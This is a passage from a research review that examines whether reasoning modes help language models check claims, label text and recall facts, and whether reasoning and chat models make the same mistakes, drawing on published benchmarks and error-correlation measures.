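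Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found that faulty reasoning matters more than this. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model no longer caught up with the trained one, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

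They also offer a mathematical argument for why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. After the usual subtraction of the average and division by the standard deviation σ, the average scores are:

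correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, attempts with correct reasoning score about +1.5 on average and the others about −0.4. Training therefore favours correct reasoning whenever α is greater than β. But if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. Yue and colleagues accept that training can make good reasoning more common. The argument explains how this can happen, but it doesn't show that training can create reasoning the base model never produces.

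The experimental reply is also limited. Wen and colleagues tested one pair of models, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems. Their judge had to reject incomplete reasoning, so a base model that skipped steps could fail even if its method was sound. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement under the new measure either. However, they cite a study in which RLVR improved ordinary pass@k for k up to 1,024.

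The base models' scores at high k probably overstate what they can solve on the hardest problems, but there is good evidence that the RLVR of 2025 mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change this.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and visual reasoning, so it may not apply to facts that a model can't work out. To settle the question for factual recall, researchers would have to compare pass@k on hard-to-guess facts before and after training. *Thinking to Recall* found gains at high k when it switched reasoning on in the same model, but it didn't vary the training. Zhang and colleagues measured reliable answers instead of pass@k, and Ma and Hewitt scored single answers. Their results show that training improves recall, but the original models might have produced many of the same facts if asked often enough.

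## Checking claims and making simple judgements

On most simple checks and judgements, more thinking raises a model's accuracy by only a few points. It can also make a model more likely to accept a claim, which raises or lowers accuracy depending on how many of the claims are true. The largest reported gain comes from a small model trained to compare claims with documents.

How thinking could help depends on the task. To check a claim from memory, a model needs a stored fact, as it does for a closed-book question, but it only has to recognise the answer. Thinking might bring up related facts that confirm or contradict the claim. When a model checks a claim against a supplied document, it has little to recall, but thinking could help it find and combine the relevant sentences or do a calculation. In expert labelling, a model sorts text into categories, for example by deciding whether a sentence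 from a central bank points towards tighter monetary policy. Thinking could help it apply the instructions, but can't show how experts treat borderline cases if neither the instructions nor the model's weights contain that information.

### Recognising a fact and producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured three abilities separately. For a basketball game, for example, they asked a model for the final score, asked it to judge the correct score, and asked it to judge an altered one. Let A be the share of true claims that the model accepts, R the share of false claims that it rejects, and α the share of users' claims that are false. The model's accuracy as a checker is then:

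V = (1 − α)A + αR

A model that always says yes scores 1 − α, and one that always says no scores α. A checker is therefore useful only if V is above the larger of these two scores. Most of the study's results use α = ½, so V is the average of A and R, and always giving the same answer scores 50%.

Models are often better at checking a fact than at producing it, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the two checks are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it accepts both scores or neither.

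To see where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a made-up disease. The models learned to check these facts before they learned to produce them, and later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce them much more than their ability to check them. This fits the theoretical point that a yes-or-no answer can require only a fraction of a bit of information. It also fits the results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which found that offering answer options removed the extra difficulty of reversed questions. If a model can already recognise a fact it struggles to produce, thinking has less room to help it check that fact.

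### More effort and more yeses

Davidson and colleagues also tested current models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. The table shows the effect of raising reasoning effort from low to medium, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Average of the two checks |
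|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% | 73% → 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% | 63% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% | 39% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% | 82% → 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% | 67% → 63% |

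The ability to produce facts stayed flat in all six models. In the GPT-5.4 family, more effort increased the bias towards saying yes (the difference between the two checking columns) from 18 points to 29 in the largest model and from 18 to 49 in GPT-5.4 mini. The bias barely changed in the two larger Gemini models, and it fell from 22 points to zero in Flash Lite because that model accepted fewer claims of both kinds.

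The GPT-5.4 models accepted more claims overall, but they also became somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 20 points more of the true claims and 11 points more of the false ones. Whether a user benefits depends on how many of the claims are false. If only 10% are false, the model's accuracy rises from 69% to 86%. If 90% are false, as they might be for someone checking suspicious rumours, it falls from 56% to 48%. Always answering "true" in the first case, or "false" in the second, would score 90%.

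GPT-5.4 nano's average is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Missing knowledge can't explain a score that low, so the model may have misread the questions, or the scoring may have penalised something else.

Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers suggest how thinking can change a verdict through guesses about the person asking, without adding knowledge. When asked about a lottery draw from August 2002, the model wrote that it had no database to consult. It then accepted the numbers, reasoning that statements in such prompts usually match the official record. In another response, it took the same lack of information as a sign that the numbers were probably invented as a test.

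Davidson and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is not a promising way to help a model produce facts. But their comparison starts at low effort, where GPT-5 had already made most of its gain on SimpleQA. A comparison that starts with thinking switched off could show a larger benefit.

### Political claims

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could check claims from memory, using claims that PolitiFact journalists had rated. The models had to match the journalists' verdict on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers compared OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with V3, and a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with the ordinary one.

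The models' scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six labels equal weight. For each label, it combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of that label's claims it finds. The chat models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Where reasoning models did better, the gain averaged 0.06, but the thinking version of Gemini scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary one.

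The test used 6,137 claims, so sample size doesn't explain why the differences look small. A gain of 0.06 is also sizeable relative to a score of 0.2, though the model is still a poor fact-checker. The pairs are less informative than the sample size suggests, because o3-mini is a small model and GPT-4o is a large one. The rating scale is also partly conventional, so a model may know all the facts behind a claim and still choose "Half true" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly true".

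Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's articles helped far more than reasoning did, and raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the six summaries a model received included the right one, so a model could get most of the labels right by copying the verdicts. The experiment shows that current models can use an answer when they have one, but it barely tests whether reasoning helps them weigh evidence.

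### Labels that experts agree on

For expert labelling, the closest test is *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study gave models the annotation guidelines and 200 items from each of five datasets labelled by specialists in finance, law and biomedicine. Four chat models answered directly and, in a separate run, after a prompt to think step by step. The table compares the best chat result on each dataset with the results of two reasoning models.

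| Task | Best chat model, direct | Best chat model, step by step | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two names in a financial document are related | 67.5% | 67.0% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Which way a sentence on monetary policy leans | 71.5% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| What type of clause a contract contains | 86.5% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| What function a passage serves in a legal decision | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
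| What role a segment plays in a Covid-19 abstract | 79.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

The reasoning models were slightly more accurate overall. Tseng and colleagues compared each of them with the best direct answers and with the best step-by-step answers, for four comparisons in all. The differences were significant only when Claude was compared with step-by-step answers, and then only on the financial relations and the Covid-19 abstracts.

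Two hundred items are too few to show that the two kinds of model are equally good. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there were 40 such items, one model would have to get at least 27 of them right for the difference to be significant, which is a lead of 7 percentage points. Claude's 5-point lead over the best direct answers on the Covid-19 abstracts was not significant (p = 0.11), though a lead of that size would matter in practice.

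The comparison also favours the chat models, because the "best chat model" is whichever of the four did best on that dataset, chosen after the results were in. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best single chat model on average, got 68.7% with direct answers, compared with 72.0% for o3-mini and 72.9% for Claude. However, the four settings and five datasets make 20 tests, and about one in 20 would come out significant by chance. The reasoning models are also unrelated to most of the chat models, so their small lead could have causes other than reasoning.

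By contrast, all the models got a little under half of the legal passages right, with or without thinking. They may misunderstand what the experts meant by the seven categories, in which case thinking longer would only make them apply the same misunderstanding more carefully.

Prompting chat models to reason gives similarly small changes. In Tseng's study, it lowered each of the four models' average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports typical gains of 1–3% for larger models on five easier labelling tasks, including news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. More elaborate methods, such as exploring a tree of possible lines of reasoning, often did no better than a direct answer, and some used 10 to 100 times as many tokens.

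### When the evidence is on the page

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found that reasoning made a far bigger difference. The task was to decide whether a document supports a claim. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 24,100 examples for which GPT-4o-mini had written a short line of reasoning and reached the right verdict. They trained a second copy on the same examples without the reasoning.

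The main test, LLMAggreFact, combines claims and documents from nine sources. SciFact contains scientific claims, and GSMClaims turns school mathematics problems into claims that require a calculation to check. The first two columns of scores give balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%. GSMClaims has equal numbers of true and false claims, so its column gives ordinary accuracy.

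| Model | Parameters | Reasons in writing first | LLMAggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, untrained for the task | 1 billion | No | 55.7% | – | – |
| The same, told to think step by step | 1 billion | Yes | 51.4% | – | – |
| ThinknCheck without reasoning | 1 billion | No | 57.5% | 21.7% | 49.4% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | Yes | 78.1% | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | No | 70.4% | – | – |
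| MiniCheck | 7 billion | No | 77.4% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

On the main test, the reasoning model beat its non-reasoning counterpart by 20.6 points, far more than any gain in the other studies of checking. One likely cause is that the document supplies the facts. Small models that Boizard and colleagues trained to reason often did worse on general knowledge questions, where a longer trace gives a model more chances to state something false. In ThinknCheck's task, the model can instead use its trace to quote the document and combine two of the document's sentences.

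Training matters at least as much. Telling the original model to think step by step lowered its score by 4.3 points, so written reasoning didn't help until the model was trained to do it for this task. The traces also came from a much stronger model, and each contains far more information than a single yes or no. The smaller model may have learned from them how to read evidence, as well as to reason before it answers. Rao and colleagues could separate these effects by training a third copy to give its verdict first and the same reasoning afterwards.

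The twin is also a weak baseline. Training on 24,100 examples raised its score by only 1.8 points, while AlignScore, a model about a third of its size, reached 70.4% without writing any reasoning. So a small model can do this task fairly well without a chain of thought, and part of the 20.6-point gap probably reflects the twin's ineffective training. On SciFact, the twin scored 21.7%, although ignoring the claim altogether would give 50%. It may have answered in the wrong format or mixed up the labels, so its 43-point deficit there shouldn't count as a benefit of reasoning.

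Arithmetic explains little of the gain. ThinknCheck scored 52.2% on claims that require a calculation, barely better than guessing. A version trained on extra science and arithmetic examples reached 61.0%.

More reasoning wasn't always better. When Rao and colleagues sorted answers by reasoning length, accuracy was highest in the middle. Models tended to accept a claim because it shared words with the document when their traces were short, and to reject claims the document supported when their traces were long. The researchers point out, though, that harder claims also lead to longer traces. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that thinking also didn't help four hybrid models notice impossible statistics in the document itself.

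### Tests that are too easy to show a difference

Companies often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. It found that larger models had less room to improve because they already judged well without reasoning.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5% of the time on an accuracy classification task at default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. All the errors were in two subsets, "nearly agree" and "ambiguous". In the first, default effort cut errors from 144 to 119, a statistically significant fall of about a sixth. In the second, accuracy was about 64% at both settings. The totals are nearly identical because most of the test was easy (a ceiling effect), so they don't show that effort is irrelevant.

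### Finding the right source

In *CiteGuard* (2025), Choi, Guo and colleagues tested a harder kind of checking, in which the model has to find the evidence. An agent reads an excerpt from a computer science paper with one citation removed, searches a database of papers, and chooses the paper that belongs there. They ran the agent with several models on 130 excerpts.

Averaged over five runs, the agent found the original citation 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 and 59.7% of the time with Kimi-K2, a chat model. People found it 69.2% of the time. In a separate analysis of a single run, R1 led by 19.2 points (95% interval 9.4 to 28.0), more than twice its 8.4-point lead in the averages. R1's scores varied considerably between runs, so that run was probably a lucky one.

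The lead also depends on what counts as correct, because several papers may support the same sentence. When experts judged whether the agent's first suggestion was appropriate, R1 and Kimi-K2 both scored 71.6%. With up to five suggestions, Kimi-K2 led by 87.8% to 82.6%. In one example, R1 re-examined its first idea and considered other searches, while Kimi-K2 stayed with the paper it had found. The models chose different papers, and the experts accepted both.

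Choi and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't depend on reasoning ability. That is plausible for finding a suitable paper, but 130 excerpts are too few to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. The two models also come from different companies and use different base models, so neither R1's lead nor the tie shows the effect of reasoning alone.

### What a character can know

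Some simple judgements require almost no specialist knowledge, but longer thinking doesn't reliably improve them. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories containing a fact that one character can't know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park, and the dog stops beside an injured person out of Mark's sight. The model must choose what Mark will do next. The correct choice is that he looks for the dog, but many models choose that he calls an ambulance.

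The researchers used 500 of these questions. In a second test, with 1,000 longer stories, the models had to decide whether any character acts on knowledge they shouldn't have. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

| Comparison | Predicting the next action | Spotting impossible knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 50% → 49% | 45% → 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 49% → 50% | 51% → 55% |
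| Kimi-K2.5, instruct → thinking | 56% → 57% | 61% → 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat → reasoning version | 47% → 55% | 53% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat → reasoning version | 50% → 57% | 59% → 61% |
| GPT-5, low → high effort | 57% → 58% | 59% → 58% |

Yang and colleagues report no clear improvement from extended reasoning. That is fair for Qwen3, Kimi and GPT-5, but the DeepSeek models gained 7 and 8 points on the first test, which is probably more than chance would produce with 500 questions. Many of the other scores are so close to guessing that a difference between modes would be hard to detect, though one might appear on an easier test.

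The researchers asked every model to write out its thinking, so the "non-thinking" versions also wrote a short chain of thought. Other studies of checking may have the same problem, since *Thinking Inertia* (2026) lists yes-or-no verification as one of the tasks where models keep thinking when told not to.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models beat chat models from the same series on ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's mental states. But the chat models won every comparison on ToMATO, another test of the same ability.

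In Yang's study, a hint helped more than extra thinking. When the researchers told the models to pay attention to what each character knows, accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 points on the first test and 12.6 on the second. The models could evidently do much of the necessary reasoning but didn't recognize that the question required it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2,100 tokens about one story and still got it wrong. With the hint, the best model reached 85% on the first test, while two people who answered 50 of the questions without the hint got 92%.

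## Whether reasoning and chat models make the same mistakes

A model still makes most of its factual errors when its reasoning is turned on, so reasoning and chat models probably miss many of the same questions. Whether shared pretraining is the reason is much less clear, because unrelated models, and even people, also tend to miss the same questions.

If shared pretraining limits both kinds of model, they should miss the same questions and, when both guess, tend to give the same wrong answer. The information bound doesn't determine whether their wrong answers match, so only experiments can test that.

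### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose a chat model gets 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, a reasoning model gets 30 wrong, and 24 of those questions are the same. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 12 questions (0.4 × 0.3 × 100).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate the overlap we would expect by chance from the rest. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of questions that both models miss is:

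p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the example, ρ = (0.24 − 0.12)/√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.53. It couldn't be higher than 0.80, because the reasoning model made only 30 errors, so the two models can have at most 30 in common.

The other measure is how often the models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If they do so on 12 of the 24 questions they both get wrong, their agreement rate is 50%. With three wrong options per question, choosing among them at random would give 33%.

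A positive correlation doesn't require shared knowledge. Suppose each model misses 10% of the questions in an easy half of the test and 60% in a hard half. Even if the models err independently within each half, the correlation between their errors (ρ) across the whole test is about 0.27.

### Agreement between unrelated models

The largest study of shared wrong answers is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%.

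On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, after adjusting for other differences. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

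Two models that err independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of nine wrong options accounts for 60% of all wrong answers and the other eight account for 5% each, the models will pick the same option 38% of the time when both are wrong. The option may be tempting because of associations learned in pretraining, or because the question is badly written.

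Mistakes in the answer key could also explain why accurate models agree more. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, about the share of SimpleQA questions that OpenAI estimates are faulty. Two models that each know 50% of the true answers, and guess at random on the rest, would give the same answer on about 36% of the questions marked wrong for both. Two models that each know 90% would do so on about 81%, because many of their shared answers would be right but marked wrong by the key.

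Faulty answer keys can't explain all the shared errors, though. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. On a set of simple, carefully checked statements, the models' errors still had a correlation of 0.28 after adjusting for the models' bias towards saying yes.

They also used small trained classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal states. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size within the larger families. It also had little practical effect. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families.

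Neither study compares reasoning models with chat models, and Gorbett and colleagues switched reasoning off in all their hybrid models. But both provide a baseline for that comparison. Unrelated models already share many errors, so a reasoning model and a chat model built from the same base model would have to share more than unrelated models do before we could attribute the overlap to their common pretraining.

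### Errors that survive thinking

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, and we can calculate from their results how many questions it got wrong in both modes. On TriviaQA, it got 38.8% of the questions wrong with reasoning off. Switching reasoning on corrected its answers to 10.2% of all the questions, which leaves 28.6% that it got wrong in both modes. The table applies the same calculation to their other tests.

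| Test | Wrong without thinking | Wrong with thinking | Wrong in both modes | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 38.8% | 34.9% | 28.6% | 13.5% | 0.65 |
| NQ_Open | 53.0% | 51.0% | 43.4% | 27.0% | 0.66 |
| PopQA | 73.1% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 51.5% | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.46 |

Thinking left 74% to 90% of the factual errors uncorrected, but only 34% of the errors in mathematics. We would expect this if missing facts cause many of the factual errors. However, the two modes share everything the model learned, both during pretraining and afterward, so the overlap can't show where the errors came from. The figures also don't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer in both modes.

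The overlap in errors is smaller when a model judges other models' answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges were wrong both with and without thinking on 1.86% of reasoning items, only with thinking on 1.72%, and only without it on 16.58%. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 between errors made with and without thinking. Thinking fixed about 90% of the errors made without it, but nearly half of the errors made with thinking were on items the judges got right without it.

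Thinking can also change the type of mistakes a model makes, even with the same weights, at least on tasks that require more than recall. In a code-writing test, *IndustryCode* (2026) found that thinking cut Doubao-1.6's reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8% but raised cases of confusing the context from 1.9% to 29.2%.

### Repeating one wrong answer

A model is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer to a question when it reasons. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 1,171 questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off.

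For each question, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are identical. If n of the eight answers are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular answer a, this chance is:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

If six answers are wrong and five of them are the same, C is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or 67%. If the six are three different answers given twice each, C is 20%.

A model makes fewer errors with thinking on, and the questions it still gets wrong may be unusual. Althoubi therefore also compared the model's answers with thinking on and off using only questions where each mode produced at least two wrong answers. The table shows four of the five tests.

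| Test | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37% → 46% | 30% → 45% |
| AIME | 13% → 26% | 10% → 19% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 64% → 77% | 65% → 75% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 62% → 74% | 68% → 77% |

Repetition rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. This consistency is good evidence of a real effect, although most of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing alone, and the nine results aren't fully independent because the two models answered the same questions. A plausible cause is that thinking removes careless slips, which vary between attempts, but leaves errors from misunderstandings and missing knowledge, which recur.

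Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer affects majority voting, also called self-consistency. If a model answers a question eight times and is right twice, the right answer wins the vote as long as the six wrong answers all differ. If those six are the same, the vote picks the wrong answer, and the agreement makes it look reliable.

On MATH-500, taking a vote of eight answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points in four models without reasoning and 1.1 points in four reasoning models. The reasoning models started at about 96% and had far fewer errors to fix, so their smaller gain is not evidence that they repeat errors more often. When Althoubi divided each gain by the share of answers that were originally wrong, he found that voting had removed about 25% of the errors in both groups. He warns against comparing raw gains between models with different accuracy, a mistake he made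 in an earlier version of the paper.

Thinking also reduced the number of questions on which repeated errors could do harm. For the two Qwen3 models, the share of questions they got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. This roughly offset the greater repetition.

The study measures repetition within each mode, not agreement between the modes, so a model could repeat one wrong answer with thinking on and a different one with it off. The results may also differ for obscure facts, since voting did reduce wrong answers in Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA tests.

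### A red herring in an economics exam

Researchers can also look for shared weaknesses by giving both kinds of model the same distracting text. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. He gave both versions to 38 models, five times each, with and without asking for an explanation.

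| Models | Right, original | Right, with red herring | Loss | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points | 17% |
| 16 that can reason but didn't here | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 points | 23% |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the groups' losses in points do not differ significantly. He notes that this doesn't prove the groups are alike. With only five models in the last group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points more harm without a reasoning mode to about 3.5 points less.

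Althoubi's warning about raw gains also applies to raw losses. A model that gets more of the original problems right has more right answers to lose, yet the reasoning models lost slightly fewer than the models with no reasoning mode. As a share of their original right answers, they lost a little over half as much. The exam therefore shows that the trap affects both kinds of model, but not that it affects them equally. It also doesn't show whether they failed on the same problems or gave the same wrong answers.

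One of Akimitsu's results seems to contradict Althoubi's. The red herring made answers slightly less stable across the five attempts for reasoning models and slightly more stable for the other models. Akimitsu infers that models without reasoning keep giving the same wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. But his measure counts changes between all answers, right or wrong, and he compared different models with random sampling turned off. Althoubi compared wrong answers from the same weights with sampling on, which is a better test of whether reasoning itself makes errors more repetitive.

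Training after pretraining can also change how often misleading examples lead a model to a wrong answer. On an economics benchmark with such examples, *EconCausal* (2025) found that the instruct versions of two Qwen3 models were 20 points more accurate than their base versions. But raising GPT-5's effort from low to high, or switching on thinking in Claude Haiku, lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7 points, because the models followed the misleading examples more often. These tests used subsets of only 100 items, but they suggest that chat training can reduce some errors learned in pretraining, and that more thinking can make others more frequent.

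### Impossible statistics

The source-evaluation experiment in *Trust, but Don't Verify* is better controlled, because four of its models answered both with and without thinking. The models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave their own estimates. In one scenario, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customer accounts reported that a company kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size should give an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%.

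The researchers measured the analyst's influence as (y − c)/(a − c), where y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other figures. If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, the analyst's influence is 27/33, or 0.82.

When asked to review the analyst's claim alone, the models nearly always noticed that the interval was impossible, but in the conversation they usually didn't act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistics in 29% of its reasoning traces for this scenario and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. Across three scenarios, impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones, with a difference of at most 0.03 for all four models in both modes.

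Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in that average. With thinking on, impossible statistics lowered the analyst's share of the total influence on Claude Opus 4.5 from 72% to 60% in the customer scenario, but raised it from 77% to 80% in a marketing scenario and from 75% to 84% in a public health scenario. No model identified the marketing error more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing the claim alone. Some of the apparent blind spot is therefore an inability to recognize the error, and in the customer scenario the models did discount the bad statistics somewhat.

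The researchers also measured this weakness at four stages of training in the open model OLMo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, valid statistics had only 0.02 more influence than impossible ones. After the last round of RLVR, the difference was 0.06. So the later reasoning training barely reduced the weakness, but didn't create it. All four versions already wrote reasoning traces, and the researchers didn't test the base model, so the weakness could come from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning.

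### Priors in chains of thought

Earlier work looked for the influence of pretraining by giving models misleading examples. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) had chat models label the emotions and moral values in short texts. The prompts included examples with labels and expert reasoning. Adding the reasoning helped the smallest model label emotions but hardly helped the larger ones.

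The researchers then shuffled the examples so that the texts, reasoning and labels no longer matched. The larger models' normal answers were closer to their answers with these meaningless examples than to the human labels, so they mostly ignored the examples and relied on what they already associated with each emotion or value. Human reviewers still judged at least 90% of these models' written reasoning to be reasonable. But the study used only 100 texts from each dataset. People also often disagree about such labels, so a difference from the human labels isn't always a mistake.

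In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that enough examples can overcome these tendencies. With four or five worked examples, wrong final answers in the examples barely affected accuracy. With 40, they cut accuracy by nearly half on school mathematics and questions about dates. On a yes-or-no task about coin flips, even an 8-billion-parameter model learned to reverse its answers.

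Both studies prompted models for a chain of thought instead of testing models trained to reason. They suggest that a model can write a fluent explanation to fit an answer it was already likely to give, and that its initial tendencies are strong but can change. Neither study shows that those tendencies stay the same after reasoning training.

### What a direct test would need

Shared pretraining is only one explanation for shared errors. People, who share no pretraining with models, find many of the same items hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that people were right on 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but on only 47.8% of those it got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in a problem can cause similar mistakes in people and models. Such items may be ambiguous or simply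 difficult. Models may also have picked up some human mistakes from training on text that people wrote.

Similar training after pretraining could also lead models to make the same mistakes. After pretraining V3, DeepSeek trained it partly on data from a version of R1, so an error that V3 and R1 share might come from that data. Even models with different bases could share errors if their developers trained them on outputs from the same strong model.

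No published study appears to have tested the prediction directly by measuring how often a chat model and a reasoning model from the same base give the same wrong answer to factual questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same family, but it measured how much their right answers overlapped on questions about mental states.

In a good test, researchers would themselves train a reasoning model and a chat model from the same base model, using separate data so that errors couldn't pass between the two. They would compare this pair with equally accurate pairs whose two models come from different bases, and run each model several times to measure how often it repeats its own errors. The questions would be open-ended and the answers carefully checked, because tempting options and faulty answer keys can also make models appear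 to share mistakes. If the same-base pair gave the same wrong answers much more often than the other pairs, shared pretraining would be the most likely cause.
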